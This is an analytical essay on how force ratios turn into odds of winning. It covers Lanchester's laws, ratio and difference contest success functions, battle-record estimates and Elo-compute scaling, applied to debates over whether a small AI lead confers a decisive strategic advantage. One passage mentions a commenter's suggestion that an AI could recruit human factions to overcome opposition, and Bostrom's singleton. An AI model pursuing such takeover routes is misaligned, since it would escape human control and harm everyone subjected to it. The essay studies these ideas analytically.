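# From capability gap to odds of victory: Lanchester's laws, force ratios, contest success functions and Elo ratings

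## What it means to turn a lead into a chance of winning

Several formal models predict who will win from the strengths of two opponents. During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester wrote equations for the attrition of armies. Economists who study lobbying, lawsuits and wars use formulas called contest success functions, and chess federations rate their players on a scale devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. The models differ considerably in how much an advantage improves the odds of winning. Lanchester's equations predict that a slightly stronger side always wins, while some of the other models make it only slightly more likely to win.

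That disagreement bears on a current argument about how far ahead in artificial intelligence a country or company would have to be before nobody could resist it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts experts' published statements into camps. Adherents of what it calls the dominance doctrine expect the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI to gain overwhelming power, and even a small lead to become insurmountable once AI systems do AI research. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher cited for this view, thinks it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Adherents of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much human work without giving anyone the military means to prevail over everyone else.

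Others take intermediate positions. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) grant that very advanced AI might defeat a rival who has only today's systems, but doubt that it would defeat a rival who is one step behind. For Jake Sullivan, the former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, the answer depends on how far AI progresses (*Foreign Affairs*, January 2026; also on the site Kritik Bakis as *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*). They argue that even a narrow lead could be decisive if progress leads to superintelligence, an AI that far outpaces humans. If progress runs into limits, they see a better case for spreading the technology than for unlimited spending at the frontier.

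Few of these writers draw a curve from strength to victory, yet all of them need one. The outcome they argue about is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), called a decisive strategic advantage. He defined it as a level of advantages, technological and other, "sufficient to enable [one] to achieve complete world domination", in the wording that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote. Its holder could overcome all opposition. The definition doesn't give the size of the lead required, so readers can't tell from it whether 10 per cent would be enough or whether it would take ten to one. The lead required also depends on the opposition. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology good enough to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not suffice now, and that domination may be a much higher bar than the ability to destroy.

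### From strength to odds

A contest success function is a formula that gives each side's probability of winning from the resources both sides commit. The most common one is the ratio form, which economists took from Gordon Tullock's work on lobbying and which has a rival built on differences:

p = A^m / (A^m + B^m)

Here A and B are the strengths of the two sides and p is A's chance of winning. The strengths affect p only through the force ratio A/B, so 110 tanks against 100 give the same odds as 1,100 against 1,000. The exponent m, on which the rest of the analysis depends, is the decisiveness parameter. Hirshleifer (1989) called it the "mass effect parameter" in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*.

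The formula can be written as betting odds, which equal the force ratio raised to the power m. A side with twice the strength has odds of 2 to 1 when m is 1, 4 to 1 when m is 2, and 1,024 to 1 when m is 10. When m is 1, the contest works like a raffle in which each unit of strength is one ticket. When m is below 1, extra strength brings diminishing returns at every level of strength, and at m = 0.5 a side ten times as strong still loses about one contest in four. As m grows without limit, the curve turns into a step, and the stronger side is certain to win. Hirshleifer pointed out that Lanchester's equations are this limiting case, as is an auction in which the highest bidder takes everything.

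Three force ratios make a convenient yardstick: 1.1 to 1 (an edge of 10 per cent), 2 to 1 and 10 to 1.

| Decisiveness parameter | 1.1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 1 | 52% | 67% | 91% |
| m = 2 | 55% | 80% | 99% |
| m = 10 | 72% | over 99.9% | near certain |

These figures are arithmetic and don't show which row describes a tank battle, a lawsuit or a race between AI laboratories. The value of m is an assumption until somebody estimates it from records of real contests. But the table can be used to check what a claim about the odds implies about m. Near equality, each per cent of extra strength adds about m/4 percentage points to the chance of winning. For a 10 per cent edge to win nine times in ten, m has to be about 23, and to win 99 times in 100 it has to be about 48. For a two-to-one edge, the corresponding values are about 3.2 and 6.6.

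Does somebody who thinks a small lead will decide everything therefore believe in an m of 23 or more? Not necessarily, and this seems to me to be where much of the argument goes astray — 

because two separate beliefs lead to the same forecast. One is a steep curve. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) contains an explicit version, a model in which technological uncertainty sets the steepness, and the smallest advantage becomes a sure win as the uncertainty goes to zero. The other belief is that the lead will not stay small. On the dominance doctrine, as Amadori and colleagues describe it, AI that improves AI widens any gap, so the two sides meet when one is far stronger, and at a hundred to one even the raffle gives the leader 99 per cent.

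*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a summary of a simulation study from 2026, is about that second belief. It distinguishes being ahead from having a lead that compounds, and notes that the great technological leads of the past, such as Britain's in machinery, eroded. The study simulated a leader and a follower under 4,000 combinations of assumptions. In between 40 and 60 per cent of the runs, the gap in income reached a hundredfold and was still widening. The model tracks income and leaves out military power and third parties, so the result supports the claim that a lead can grow but does not show how strength affects the chance of victory.

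Hirshleifer also allowed p to mean the share of the prize that a side receives, instead of its chance of winning. The two meanings may give similar results on average for a market or a disputed territory, but they differ for a decisive strategic advantage, because a side that is certain to get two thirds of the world does not dominate it.

### Ten per cent of what?

People use the word "edge" for at least three things. A side can have more units, such as 110 tanks against 100. It can have units of higher quality, which in Lanchester's equations is the rate at which one unit destroys enemy units. Or it can have a higher rating, as in chess.

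Leads in numbers, quality and Elo rating do not convert into one another at a fixed rate. Hirshleifer suggests accounting for better units by multiplying each side's resources by an effectiveness coefficient, which makes being 10 per cent better worth exactly as much as having 10 per cent more. Under Lanchester's square law, strength is quality times the square of numbers, so 110 ordinary tanks beat 100 tanks that are each 10 per cent better. A 10 per cent higher Elo rating has no fixed value, because only the difference between two ratings counts. A player rated 1,100 has an expected score of 64 per cent against one rated 1,000, while a player rated 2,750 has an expected score of 81 per cent against one rated 2,500.

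The same problem arises in the AI literature. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that domination might require AI at capability level 30 while competitors are at level 15. The force ratio depends on how much strength each level adds, so it need not be two to one. If each level adds 10 per cent, the ratio is about 4 to 1; if each level doubles strength, it is 32,768 to 1. Leads measured in months also need converting. If strength doubles every seven months, a one-month lead gives a 10 per cent advantage, and a ten-to-one advantage requires a lead of 23 months. If strength doubles every four months, a one-month lead gives a 19 per cent advantage, and ten to one requires about 13 months.

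Real measurements of the American lead over China vary just as widely. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* credits the United States with 40 notable models in 2024 against China's 15, or 2.7 to 1, and with about 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance (the computing power of linked AI chips) in May 2025 against 15 per cent, or 5 to 1. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) puts private investment in 2024 at $109 billion against $9.3 billion, nearly 12 to 1. The ratio form with m = 1 converts these three ratios into American chances of winning of 73, 83 and 92 per cent. But *Mutually Assured Deregulation* also argues that these resources have not produced a durable gap in what the models can do, and on that measure the odds would be much nearer to even. None of these four comparisons measures military strength.

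The unit that matters for measuring a lead can change. In the comments on KatjaGrace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, a reading-group post about Bostrom's chapter, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote that if the capacity to do AI research suddenly became the most important resource, a company could go from having 0.01 per cent of the world's resources to having 90 per cent. He thought such a jump was not too likely, and that a slow change of the same size would be harmless by comparison because others would see it coming.

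### Battle, war and lasting control

"Winning" can mean winning one engagement, winning a war, or gaining control that lasts. The American campaign against Iran in 2026 shows the difference between the first two. *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) reports that in 39 days the United States carried out more than 13,000 strikes and lost seven service members, while Iran launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones. When the essay appeared in June, the Iranian government was still in place and kept its hold on the Strait of Hormuz, and the United States had not achieved its objectives. A war's outcome depends on what each side has to accomplish, and a government that only has to survive has the easier task.

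If a war consists of many independent engagements and the side with more victories wins it, repetition increases the advantage from a small edge. At m = 1, a 10 per cent edge gives a 52 per cent chance of winning a single engagement, but about a 68 per cent chance of winning a war of 101 engagements and a 93 per cent chance with 1,001. Repetition hurts the stronger side if it has to win every time. With a ten-to-one edge, it has a 91 per cent chance of success in each of six tasks but completes all six only 56 per cent of the time.

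A disarming nuclear strike is closer to the second case. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, lists six requirements that an attacker must meet at the same time, including finding every submarine, destroying every silo and stopping the missiles that survive. The tasks are not really independent, because good missile defence makes up for some missed silos, and Pimpale expects a large AI lead to make several of them affordable together. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani are more doubtful. In their interview with Rodriguez, they say that even a first strike that is 95 per cent effective would not change the stakes. If that figure means the share of weapons destroyed, 20 warheads out of 400 remain. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that any decisive military advantage requires both the ability to undermine nuclear deterrents and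 a leap in capability too fast for others to match.

Bostrom's definition requires the holder to overcome all opposition, not just one rival. Suppose a leader has strength 2 and three rivals have strength 1 each. If all four compete separately, the ratio form for several players gives the leader a 57 per cent chance of winning at m = 2 and 99.7 per cent at m = 10, because a higher m favours the strongest side more. If the three rivals pool their strength, they become the strongest side, and the leader's chance falls to 31 per cent at m = 2 and under 2 per cent at m = 10.

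Rivals do not always unite. Commenters on KatjaGrace's post argued over the Spanish conquests in America, where a few hundred men brought down empires of millions. One objected that far more than a few hundred fought, since many local rebels joined the Spanish. Another, Daniel Kokotajlo, replied that an AI could recruit human factions in the same way. Both remarks suggest that the size of the original force is a poor guide to the force ratio in the fighting.

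Lasting control is even harder to express as a single p. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a state with a decisive advantage as able to move international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy". But a hierarchy can face challengers every year, from inside and outside, and Amadori and colleagues think it unclear whether the winner of an AI race could stay stable internally. A ruler with a 99 per cent chance of defeating each year's challenge has only about a 60 per cent chance of lasting fifty years. A singleton, Bostrom's term for an order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, avoids these repeated contests because it can prevent any threat to its own supremacy.

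## Ratio and difference forms, fitted to battle records

Tullock's 1980 ratio form came out of his work on lobbying, so its origin gives no reason to think the formula is right for battles. He had argued in 1967, as Hwang (2009) recounts in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, that a group obtaining a tariff or a monopoly from its government takes income from others without compensating them, much as a thief does.

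Hirshleifer wanted to cover wars, strikes and lawsuits as well, and he objected that economists had looked at only one of two natural possibilities. Success might depend on the difference between the two sides' resources instead of on their ratio. His difference form is a logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(k(B − A)))

The constant k plays the same role as m in the ratio form: a higher k makes the same lead count for more. Expressed as odds, the formula is exp(k(A − B)), so each extra unit of lead multiplies the odds by the same factor, whatever the size of the armies. At k = 0.04, a value Hirshleifer uses in his examples, the factor is about 1.04, and a lead of about 17 units doubles the odds.

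Suppose one side leads by 10 units. The difference form gives it a 60 per cent chance of winning whether the forces are 20 against 10 or 1,010 against 1,000. The ratio form with m = 1 gives it 67 per cent in the small contest and 50.2 per cent in the large one. Most people would probably find the ratio form more plausible here, since ten extra soldiers among a thousand seem negligible. But the difference form also gives odd results when the force ratio stays fixed and the armies grow. The table shows the stronger side's chance at k = 0.04.

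| Strength of the weaker side | 1.1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.1% | 51% | 59% |
| 10 | 51% | 60% | 97% |
| 100 | 60% | 98% | near certain |
| 1,000 | 98% | near certain | near certain |

In the difference form, the effect of a 10 per cent edge on the odds depends on how large the forces are. When both sides keep investing, an early lead can become more or less decisive, depending on the formula and on how the gap changes. If both forces grow at the same rate, from 110 against 100 to 1,100 against 1,000, the odds stay the same in the ratio form, but the difference form turns a modest favourite into a near-certain winner. If both grow but the gap stays at 10 units, the odds stay the same in the difference form and move back towards even in the ratio form.

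Close to equality the two forms are hard to tell apart at any one size. The difference form then behaves like a ratio form whose m equals k times the size of the forces: about 4 when each side has 100 units, about 40 when each has 1,000. (It also follows that k changes with the unit of counting, soldiers or battalions, while m does not.)

Hirshleifer had two objections to the ratio form as a description of fighting. First, a side that commits nothing loses everything to an opponent who commits anything at all. Under the difference form with k = 0.04, it keeps 40 per cent against 10 units and about 2 per cent against 100. He thought this realistic, because a conqueror has to find and extract the spoils even when nobody resists. Second, military experience suggested to him that an extra unit helps most when it takes a force from slightly smaller than the enemy's to slightly larger. The difference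 form is steepest at equal strength, but in the ratio form with m = 2, returns start to diminish once a side has 58 units against 100.

The second complaint depends on how extra strength is measured. If it is measured in per cent instead of in units, the ratio form is also steepest at equality, for every value of m. Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to fit clashes on an open battlefield with full information and weapons that stay effective, and the difference form to fit where there are refuges, poor information and distracted victors.

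Both formulas can also be derived from luck. In *Contest Functions*, Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya model each side's performance as its strength combined with a random shock, and the better performance wins. If the shock is added to strength and follows a particular bell-like distribution, the result is the difference form. If it multiplies strength, the result is the ratio form, and a higher m means that luck matters less. At m = 1, a typical swing of luck (one standard deviation) multiplies or divides the ratio of the two performances by about six. At m = 10 the swing is about 20 per cent. At m = 23, the value at which a 10 per cent edge wins nine times in ten, it is only about 8 per cent, so a small edge can be that reliable only if luck typically shifts the ratio by less than the edge does.

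### What the axioms settle

Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, instead started with properties that a sensible formula ought to have and worked out which formulas have them. Some of these properties are hard to dispute: the chances must add up to one, more effort must raise a contestant's own chance and lower the others', and two contestants who swap efforts must also swap chances.

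The remaining two conditions concern contests with more than two parties, and they matter most. Consistency requires that when some contestants drop out, those who remain keep their chances relative to one another. Independence from irrelevant alternatives, which Skaperdas calls the key axiom, requires that a contest between two parties depend only on their own efforts. If three states have strengths 2, 1 and 1, and m is 2, the strongest has a 67 per cent chance of winning a three-way contest and each of the others has 17 per cent, so the strongest is four times as likely to win as either rival. If one of the weaker states drops out, the strongest has an 80 per cent chance and the other has 20 per cent, which is still a ratio of four to one.

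Together, the conditions require the formula to be f(A) / (f(A) + f(B)), where f is an increasing function of strength. If we also require the chances to stay the same when every side's strength is multiplied by the same factor (invariance to scale), f must be a power of strength, which gives the ratio form. If we instead require them to stay the same when the same amount is added to every side's strength, f must be an exponential, which gives Hirshleifer's difference form.

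Independence is a strong assumption about wars. It fails when a state has to keep a third of its army on another frontier, or receives weapons from a neutral neighbour. Invariance to scale is an empirical claim that doubling both armies leaves the odds unchanged. It is sometimes defended on the ground that counting battalions instead of regiments should not matter, but the difference form can also accommodate a change of units by adjusting k. The axioms also leave open the values of m and k, which determine how much an advantage changes the odds.

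Later authors have relaxed the conditions one at a time. If the odds can depend on which side is which, as well as on strength, a constant weight can represent a defender's position or a judge's bias. The weight multiplies one side's strength after it is raised to the power m. A weight of 1.5 gives that side a 60 per cent chance of winning when strengths are equal. To restore even odds, the opponent needs a force ratio of 1.5 to 1 when m is 1 but only 1.04 to 1 when m is 10, so a steeper curve reduces the extra troops needed to offset the same weight.

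Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, describe a version of the ratio form that allows for draws by adding a constant to the denominator. They suggest thinking of the constant as a third contestant, Nature, whose victory means a stalemate. With m = 1 and Nature at 100 units, a side with 110 units beats one with 100 in 35 per cent of battles, loses 32 per cent and draws the rest. If both armies are ten times larger and Nature stays at 100, draws fall below 5 per cent.

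Cubel and Sanchez-Pages (2016), in *An axiomatization of difference-form contest success functions*, dropped consistency because it rules out a case found in sport, where a team with no chance of winning the tournament may still beat another team on the day. They replaced it with a different rule for comparing pairs. In the resulting formula for two contestants, each one's chance of winning is one half plus half the difference between its "impact" and its opponent's, cut off at 0 and 1. If invariance to scale is added, a contestant's impact is a constant plus a multiple of the logarithm of its strength. With that multiple set at 1 and equal constants, a 10 per cent advantage in strength gives a 55 per cent chance of winning, two to one gives 85 per cent, and 2.72 to one or more gives certainty. No ratio form with a finite m gives certainty at a finite ratio of strengths. Unequal constants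 give one contestant a head start, and at equal strength a gap of 0.2 between them gives that contestant a 60 per cent chance of winning.

Cubel and Sanchez-Pages classify Hirshleifer's logistic curve as a ratio form, because it satisfies consistency, and count only formulas like their own as difference forms. Here "difference form" still means Hirshleifer's form.

### Why the ratio form allows no peace

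So far, each side's strength has been fixed. Hirshleifer's main argument against the ratio form arises when each side chooses how much to commit, at a cost of 1 per unit, for a prize worth V. He looked for equilibria, pairs of commitments where neither side would gain by changing only its own.

In his first example, both sides value the prize at V = 100 and k is 0.04. If neither commits anything, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 50. If one side commits ten units, its chance rises to 59.9 per cent, which adds 9.9 to its expected winnings but uses up 10. The first unit adds V × k / 4, which is exactly 1, and each later unit adds less, so neither side gains by arming alone and peace is an equilibrium. This kind of peace requires a prize worth no more than 4/k, which is 100 here, so the example is right at the limit. If better weapons raised k to 0.08, the limit would fall to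 50.

Under the ratio form, it is not stable for both sides to commit nothing. Against an opponent that commits nothing, the smallest positive commitment raises a side's chance of winning from 50 to 100 per cent, so committing one unit raises its expected payoff from 50 to 99. With m = 1, both sides end up committing 25 units and still have even chances. Each then has an expected payoff of 25, and their combined commitments use up half the prize.

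The second example keeps k at 0.04 and makes the prize worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. Both can buy the same arms at the same price, so the "stronger" side is the one that values the prize more. For the side with the prize of 100, no unit ever earns back more than it costs, so it commits nothing. The other side adds units until the last one just pays for itself, which happens when 400 × 0.04 × p × (1 − p) = 1. This gives p = 0.933 and a commitment of 65.8 units, for a profit of 307. The side that commits nothing keeps a 6.7 per cent share, worth 6.7. It would do worse by resisting, since matching the 65.8 units would buy an even chance worth 50 and leave it with a loss of about 16.

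The ratio form cannot produce this outcome either. If the weaker side committed nothing, the stronger would need very little force to take everything and would cut back to almost zero. The weaker side could then compete with little force, so it would fight after all. With m = 1, the two sides settle at 64 units against 16, which gives the side that cares more an 80 per cent chance of winning.

States sometimes live in peace or give in without a fight, and Hirshleifer took this as evidence for his form. The evidence is limited because his model leaves out negotiation, threats and armies kept in reserve, any of which could also explain why a war was not fought. He also left the model unfinished, because he found no equilibrium in which each side picks one fixed commitment when the prizes differ only moderately. Ewerhart (2021) completed it in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer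 Contest*, showing that there is always exactly one equilibrium. It can be peace, submission, insurgency or what he calls war, in which the sides randomise. In an insurgency, the stronger side holds a constant force, while the weaker side usually does nothing but occasionally attacks with more than the stronger side has deployed.

### What the battle records give

Few people have tried to estimate these curves from actual fighting. Hwang used two samples in his dissertation. The first has 315 battles from Gaston Bodart's 1908 compilation, with the number of men on each side. Hwang calls them seventeenth-century battles, but the largest group, 108, is from the War of the Spanish Succession, which began in 1701. The armies range from 1,000 to 260,000 men, with a median of 15,000. The second sample has 188 observations from the Second World War, collected by the retired US colonel Trevor Dupuy.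 It gives only the ratio of the two sides' "combat power", a score of fighting strength rather than a headcount.

Each battle has a winner and a loser, and counting it twice would exaggerate the evidence. Hwang therefore flipped a fair coin to decide from whose side each early battle entered the data. He also included terms for particular armies and wars, to allow for the fact that some armies fought better than others of the same size. His estimate of m is 0.70 for the early battles, with a standard error of 0.12, and 3.42 for the Second World War, with a standard error of 0.68. When he entered every early battle from both sides and corrected for the duplication, m came out at 0.80. For two sides of equal quality, his main estimates imply these chances of winning:

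| Sample | m | 1.1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 315 early battles, by headcount | 0.70 | 52% | 62% | 83% |
| 188 Second World War observations, by combat power | 3.42 | 58% | 91% | over 99.9% |

Both values are a very long way from the 23 that would make a 10 per cent edge win nine times in ten.

These two samples cannot show how much of the rise from 0.70 to 3.42 comes from war becoming more decisive between 1700 and 1944, and how much comes from the switch from headcounts to combat-power scores. A headcount leaves out artillery, training and ground, and a noisy measure of strength makes the curve look flatter than it is. A combat-power score presumably leaves out less.

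Hwang could compare the two forms only on the early battles, because the difference form needs absolute numbers. He built a more general formula that contains both as special cases, with an extra parameter he calls the elasticity of augmentation. When the enemy adds one man, a side keeps its odds constant by adding a number of men equal to the ratio of its force to the enemy's, raised to the power of this elasticity. An elasticity of 0 gives the difference form, in which the side always needs one more man, and an elasticity of 1 gives the ratio form, in which a side twice as large as its enemy needs two. Hwang estimated the elasticity at 1.13, with a standard error of 0.22, which fits the ratio form and is far from the difference form. Four further runs with altered samples or controls gave values between 1.00 and 1.28. *Technology of military conflict, military spending, and war* (Hwang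 2012) develops the formula further, again with battles from both periods.

This counts against Hirshleifer's difference form for pitched battles, at least those fought in the open with muskets and pikes, though he arguably expected the ratio form to hold under those conditions anyway. Neither form fits well. The ratio form, even with the extra terms for armies and wars, predicted 68 per cent of the early battles correctly, compared with 65 per cent for the difference form and about 50 per cent for random guessing.

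Ralph Rotte and Christoph Schmidt studied what besides numbers decides a battle. According to Jia and Skaperdas, the pair used battle data assembled by Dupuy's organisation, running from 1600 into the second half of the twentieth century. They estimated the attacker's chance of success from the force ratio and historians' ratings of leadership, morale, surprise and other qualities. The average force ratio was 2.16. An increase of one in the ratio, such as from two to one to three to one, was associated with a chance of success about 5 percentage points higher. Better leadership was associated with an increase of 45 points, better morale with 27, better intelligence with 26 and surprise with 14. Technology had no effect that they could distinguish from zero.

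They did not estimate m, but a rough conversion is possible. If attackers won between 50 and 70 per cent of the time at the average force ratio, 5 percentage points per unit of ratio corresponds to an m of about a half. That is close to Hwang's figure for the early battles, but implies an even flatter curve.

Those large effects for leadership and morale may partly reflect hindsight, because the historians who rated the armies knew who had won and could easily have credited the winners with brilliant leadership. Dan Reiter and Allan Stam, who used the same data to study democracies at war, thought this bias was small because strong hindsight would have tied nearly every rating to victory, but few were tied to it. In Rotte and Schmidt's results, however, leadership, morale, intelligence, logistics and surprise are all tied to victory. If hindsight inflated these ratings, they absorbed some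 of the effect of numbers, and the true effect of the force ratio is larger than 5 points.

The more serious bias comes from battles that never took place. A commander who is outnumbered two to one and has no compensating advantage will usually retreat, so the outnumbered armies in the records are disproportionately those that had a reason to stand. Suppose that m is really 3. An army facing twice its number then wins about one time in ten on open ground, but half the time on a hill that doubles its effective strength. If commanders accept battle at such odds only when they hold the hill, and the data include troop numbers but not terrain, then armies with a two-to-one advantage will appear to win only 50 per cent of battles, and numbers will appear to have no effect. This selection pushes estimates of m down. The estimates describe battles that both sides were willing to fight or could not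 escape, so a side that could force battle on an unwilling enemy should expect its advantage to count for more.

Jia and Skaperdas raise the related difficulty that each side can adjust the forces it commits according to how the fighting is going. A side that is winning comfortably may send troops elsewhere, which makes it look as if victory took fewer troops than it did. A side that is losing may give up and withdraw, which makes the winner's superiority look like the cause of a result that was already settled. They expect this to matter less in large battles than in small ones. One of their remedies is to discard every observation in which the two sides reacted to each other, but that would probably leave few battles.

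### How repetition raises m

An m of 0.70 or 3.42 describes one battle. Repeated battles magnify a small edge, and for one simple kind of war we can calculate their exact effect on m.

Suppose that two sides fight round after round, that A wins each round with odds of A to B (the raffle, m = 1), and that the war ends when one side has won N more rounds than it has lost. Any sequence of rounds that ends in victory for A contains d defeats and d + N victories for A, for some number d. Swapping the victories and defeats gives a sequence that ends in victory for B, in which A wins N fewer rounds and B wins N more. The original sequence is therefore (A/B)^N times as likely as the swapped one. Every sequence that ends in victory for A has exactly one such partner, and the factor is the same for every pair, so the odds that A wins the war are also (A/B)^N, which is the ratio form with m = N.

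A 10 per cent edge then gives a 52 per cent chance of winning a single round, a 72 per cent chance of winning a war with N = 10 and a 99 per cent chance with N = 50. With that edge, it takes about 93 rounds on average for one side to pull ten ahead, and more than a thousand for one side to pull fifty ahead. If each round follows a ratio form with exponent m, the exponent for the whole war is N times m, so battles with m = 0.70 in a war with N = 10 give the war an exponent of 7.

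With m = 7, a 10 per cent edge wins 66 per cent of wars and a two-to-one edge wins 99 per cent. With the same N but battles like those in Hwang's second sample, where m is 3.42, a 10 per cent edge wins 96 per cent of wars. Winning nine wars in ten with a 10 per cent edge would require a lead of about 33 battles in the first case and 7 in the second. For comparison, the whole War of the Spanish Succession contributes 108 battles to Hwang's data, with victories on both sides.

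Increasing the amount of effort does not have this effect if only the best single result counts. Michael Baye and Heidrun Hoppe, whose work Jia and colleagues summarise, studied a research tournament in which every experiment yields an idea of random value and the firm with the best idea wins the patent. If one firm runs 110 experiments and the other 100, each of the 210 ideas is equally likely to be the best, so the larger firm wins 52 per cent of the time. With 1,100 experiments against 1,000, it still wins 52 per cent of the time. The exponent remains 1 because the smaller firm can win with a single lucky experiment, whereas the weaker side in a long war has to be lucky many times.

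The result for wars assumes that the rounds are independent and that the odds never change, which is not true of real campaigns. When the loser of a round also loses troops, the next round is more lopsided and the curve becomes even steeper, as in Lanchester's equations, which correspond to a very large m. When the loser learns, calls in reserves or falls back towards its own depots while the winner's supply lines stretch, the curve flattens.

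Errors that last the whole war weaken the argument more. Suppose a government believes itself 10 per cent stronger, but there is one chance in four that it is actually weaker by the same margin. The stronger side almost always wins a long enough war, so as the war lengthens, the government's chance of victory approaches 75 per cent but cannot exceed it.

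## Board games: ratings, extra compute and missing pieces

Battle records are few and noisy, and nobody can rerun a battle with a larger army. With board games, a researcher can do the equivalent by giving one program exactly twice the computing power of another and having them play each other thousands of times. The rules determine who wins each game.

The usual measure of a player's strength is the Elo rating. If players A and B have ratings a and b, A's expected score is

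p = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 76 per cent, 400 points give 91 per cent and 800 give 99 per cent. Only the difference between the ratings matters, so this is Hirshleifer's difference form, with k at about 0.0058 per point.

The Elo formula is also the ratio form with m = 1. If we define A's strength as A = 10^(a/400) and B's as B = 10^(b/400), then 10^((b − a)/400) is B/A, and the formula becomes p = A / (A + B). Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. On this scale, 10 per cent more strength corresponds to 17 extra rating points, twice the strength to 120 and ten times the strength to 400.

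Any ratio form becomes a difference form if we measure strength by its logarithm, so the choice between them can be a question of units. The two forms differ in substance only for quantities we can count without looking at the results, such as soldiers or computing power. The difference form holds for soldiers if every extra thousand adds the same number of rating points, and the ratio form holds if every doubling does.

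Here m = 1 by convention, because rating systems define a player's "strength" as whatever number reproduces the results. To find m for a real resource, we need to know how many rating points the resource adds.

### Draws, cycles and very long odds

An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it can be higher than the chance of winning. A player who scores 64 per cent may have won 64 games in 100 and lost 36, or won 28 and drawn 72. This matters in chess because draws become common as play improves. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, tested a home-made chess program against the engine Stockfish 13 in matches of 100 games. When the program moved without searching ahead, its closest match had 24 draws. At its deepest search, it scored 53 per cent against a much stronger setting of Stockfish, with 25 wins, 56 draws and 19 losses. Only outright victory counts for a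 decisive strategic advantage, so the relevant figure there would be the 25 per cent of games won, not the 53 per cent score.

A single number per player also cannot represent a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If one program always plays rock, another paper and a third scissors, each beats one rival and loses to the other. All three therefore get the same rating, and the formula predicts an even chance in games whose result is certain. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, calls the assumption that there are no such cycles the central limitation of the Elo system.

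The problem also occurs in chess, in a milder form. Braun rated the program separately against two settings of Stockfish. When the program examined 100 positions before each move, its ratings were 2,328 and 2,456. When it examined 100,000, the two ratings differed by four points.

The Bradley–Terry model is weakest where the rating gap is largest. It assumes that odds multiply, so if A beats B ten times as often as B beats A, and B has the same advantage over C, then A must beat C a hundred times as often as C beats A. A gap of 2,000 points is usually inferred from a chain of such steps, because few people can run enough games to check it directly. Jones found a gap of that size between random and perfect play on the largest board he used. The formula gives the random player one win in 100,000 games (Jones writes one in a million), but he could run only 64,000 games for each pairing with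 a top player. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, had the same problem with a gap of 1,200 points. Some of their programs never won a game against a perfect opponent, so the calculation gave those programs a rating of minus infinity. Neumann and Gros therefore added deliberately weakened copies of the perfect player as opponents of intermediate strength.

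### What extra compute buys

Jones studied how playing strength depends on the computing power used for training. He chose Hex, in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their two sides wins. He trained the programs with the AlphaZero method, in which a neural network plays against itself, searching through possible continuations to improve its moves, and then learns from the resulting games. Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, saved 2,800 snapshots during training, and had each pair of snapshots play 1,024 games.

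Between random play and perfect play, the best rating attainable rose by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. We can turn this into a value of m. Suppose that tenfold compute adds G points, and that A has r times as much compute as B. A's lead is then G × log10(r) points. Elo odds are 10 to the power of the lead divided by 400, which comes to r^(G/400). This is the ratio form in compute, with

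m = G / 400

For Hex that gives m = 1.25. Jones summarised the result as a rule that a player with twice the compute wins about two games in three. The fitted slope gives a slightly higher figure, 70 per cent; exactly two thirds would require m = 1, or 400 points per tenfold increase in compute. Neumann and Gros, working from Jones's data, put the exponent at about 1.3. The estimate also depends on how the players are rated. When Jones rated every snapshot only by its games against a single top player, which rules out any effect of cycles, the slope was 600 points and m was 1.5.

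The two-in-three rule reminded Jones of a toy model that he credits to Paul Christiano. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the player with the highest number wins. This is the same mechanism as in Baye and Hoppe's patent tournament, and it gives m = 1 exactly. Jones suggested that a Hex player may in effect have a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, and that whoever picks the better strategy wins. He said the resemblance might be a coincidence.

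Neumann and Gros repeated the exercise for Connect Four and for Pentago, a five-in-a-row game in which players end each turn by rotating a quarter of the board. They trained every configuration six times and rated 1,326 Connect Four programs and 714 Pentago programs. The exponent for training compute was 0.55 in both games, although Pentago allows up to 288 moves per turn and Connect Four at most seven. They could not explain why it was less than half of Jones's. The two studies used different games and different networks, with Jones increasing both depth and width while Neumann and Gros kept the depth fixed. They also warned that tuning the training procedure could change the values. They report that Liu and colleagues' results from training humanoid players in simulated football imply an exponent of roughly 0.5 for the amount of training data.

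A program can also use computing power to search during the game. Braun's ratings with 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 searches per move were 2,456, 2,925, 3,114 and 3,251. The first tenfold increase added 469 points, the second 189 and the third 137, so m fell from 1.17 to 0.47 to 0.34.

| Resource | m | 1.1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, Hex | 1.25 | 53% | 70% | 95% |
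| Training compute, Connect Four and Pentago | 0.55 | 51% | 59% | 78% |
| Search, chess, from 100 to 1,000 | 1.17 | 53% | 69% | 94% |
| Search, chess, from 10,000 to 100,000 | 0.34 | 51% | 56% | 69% |

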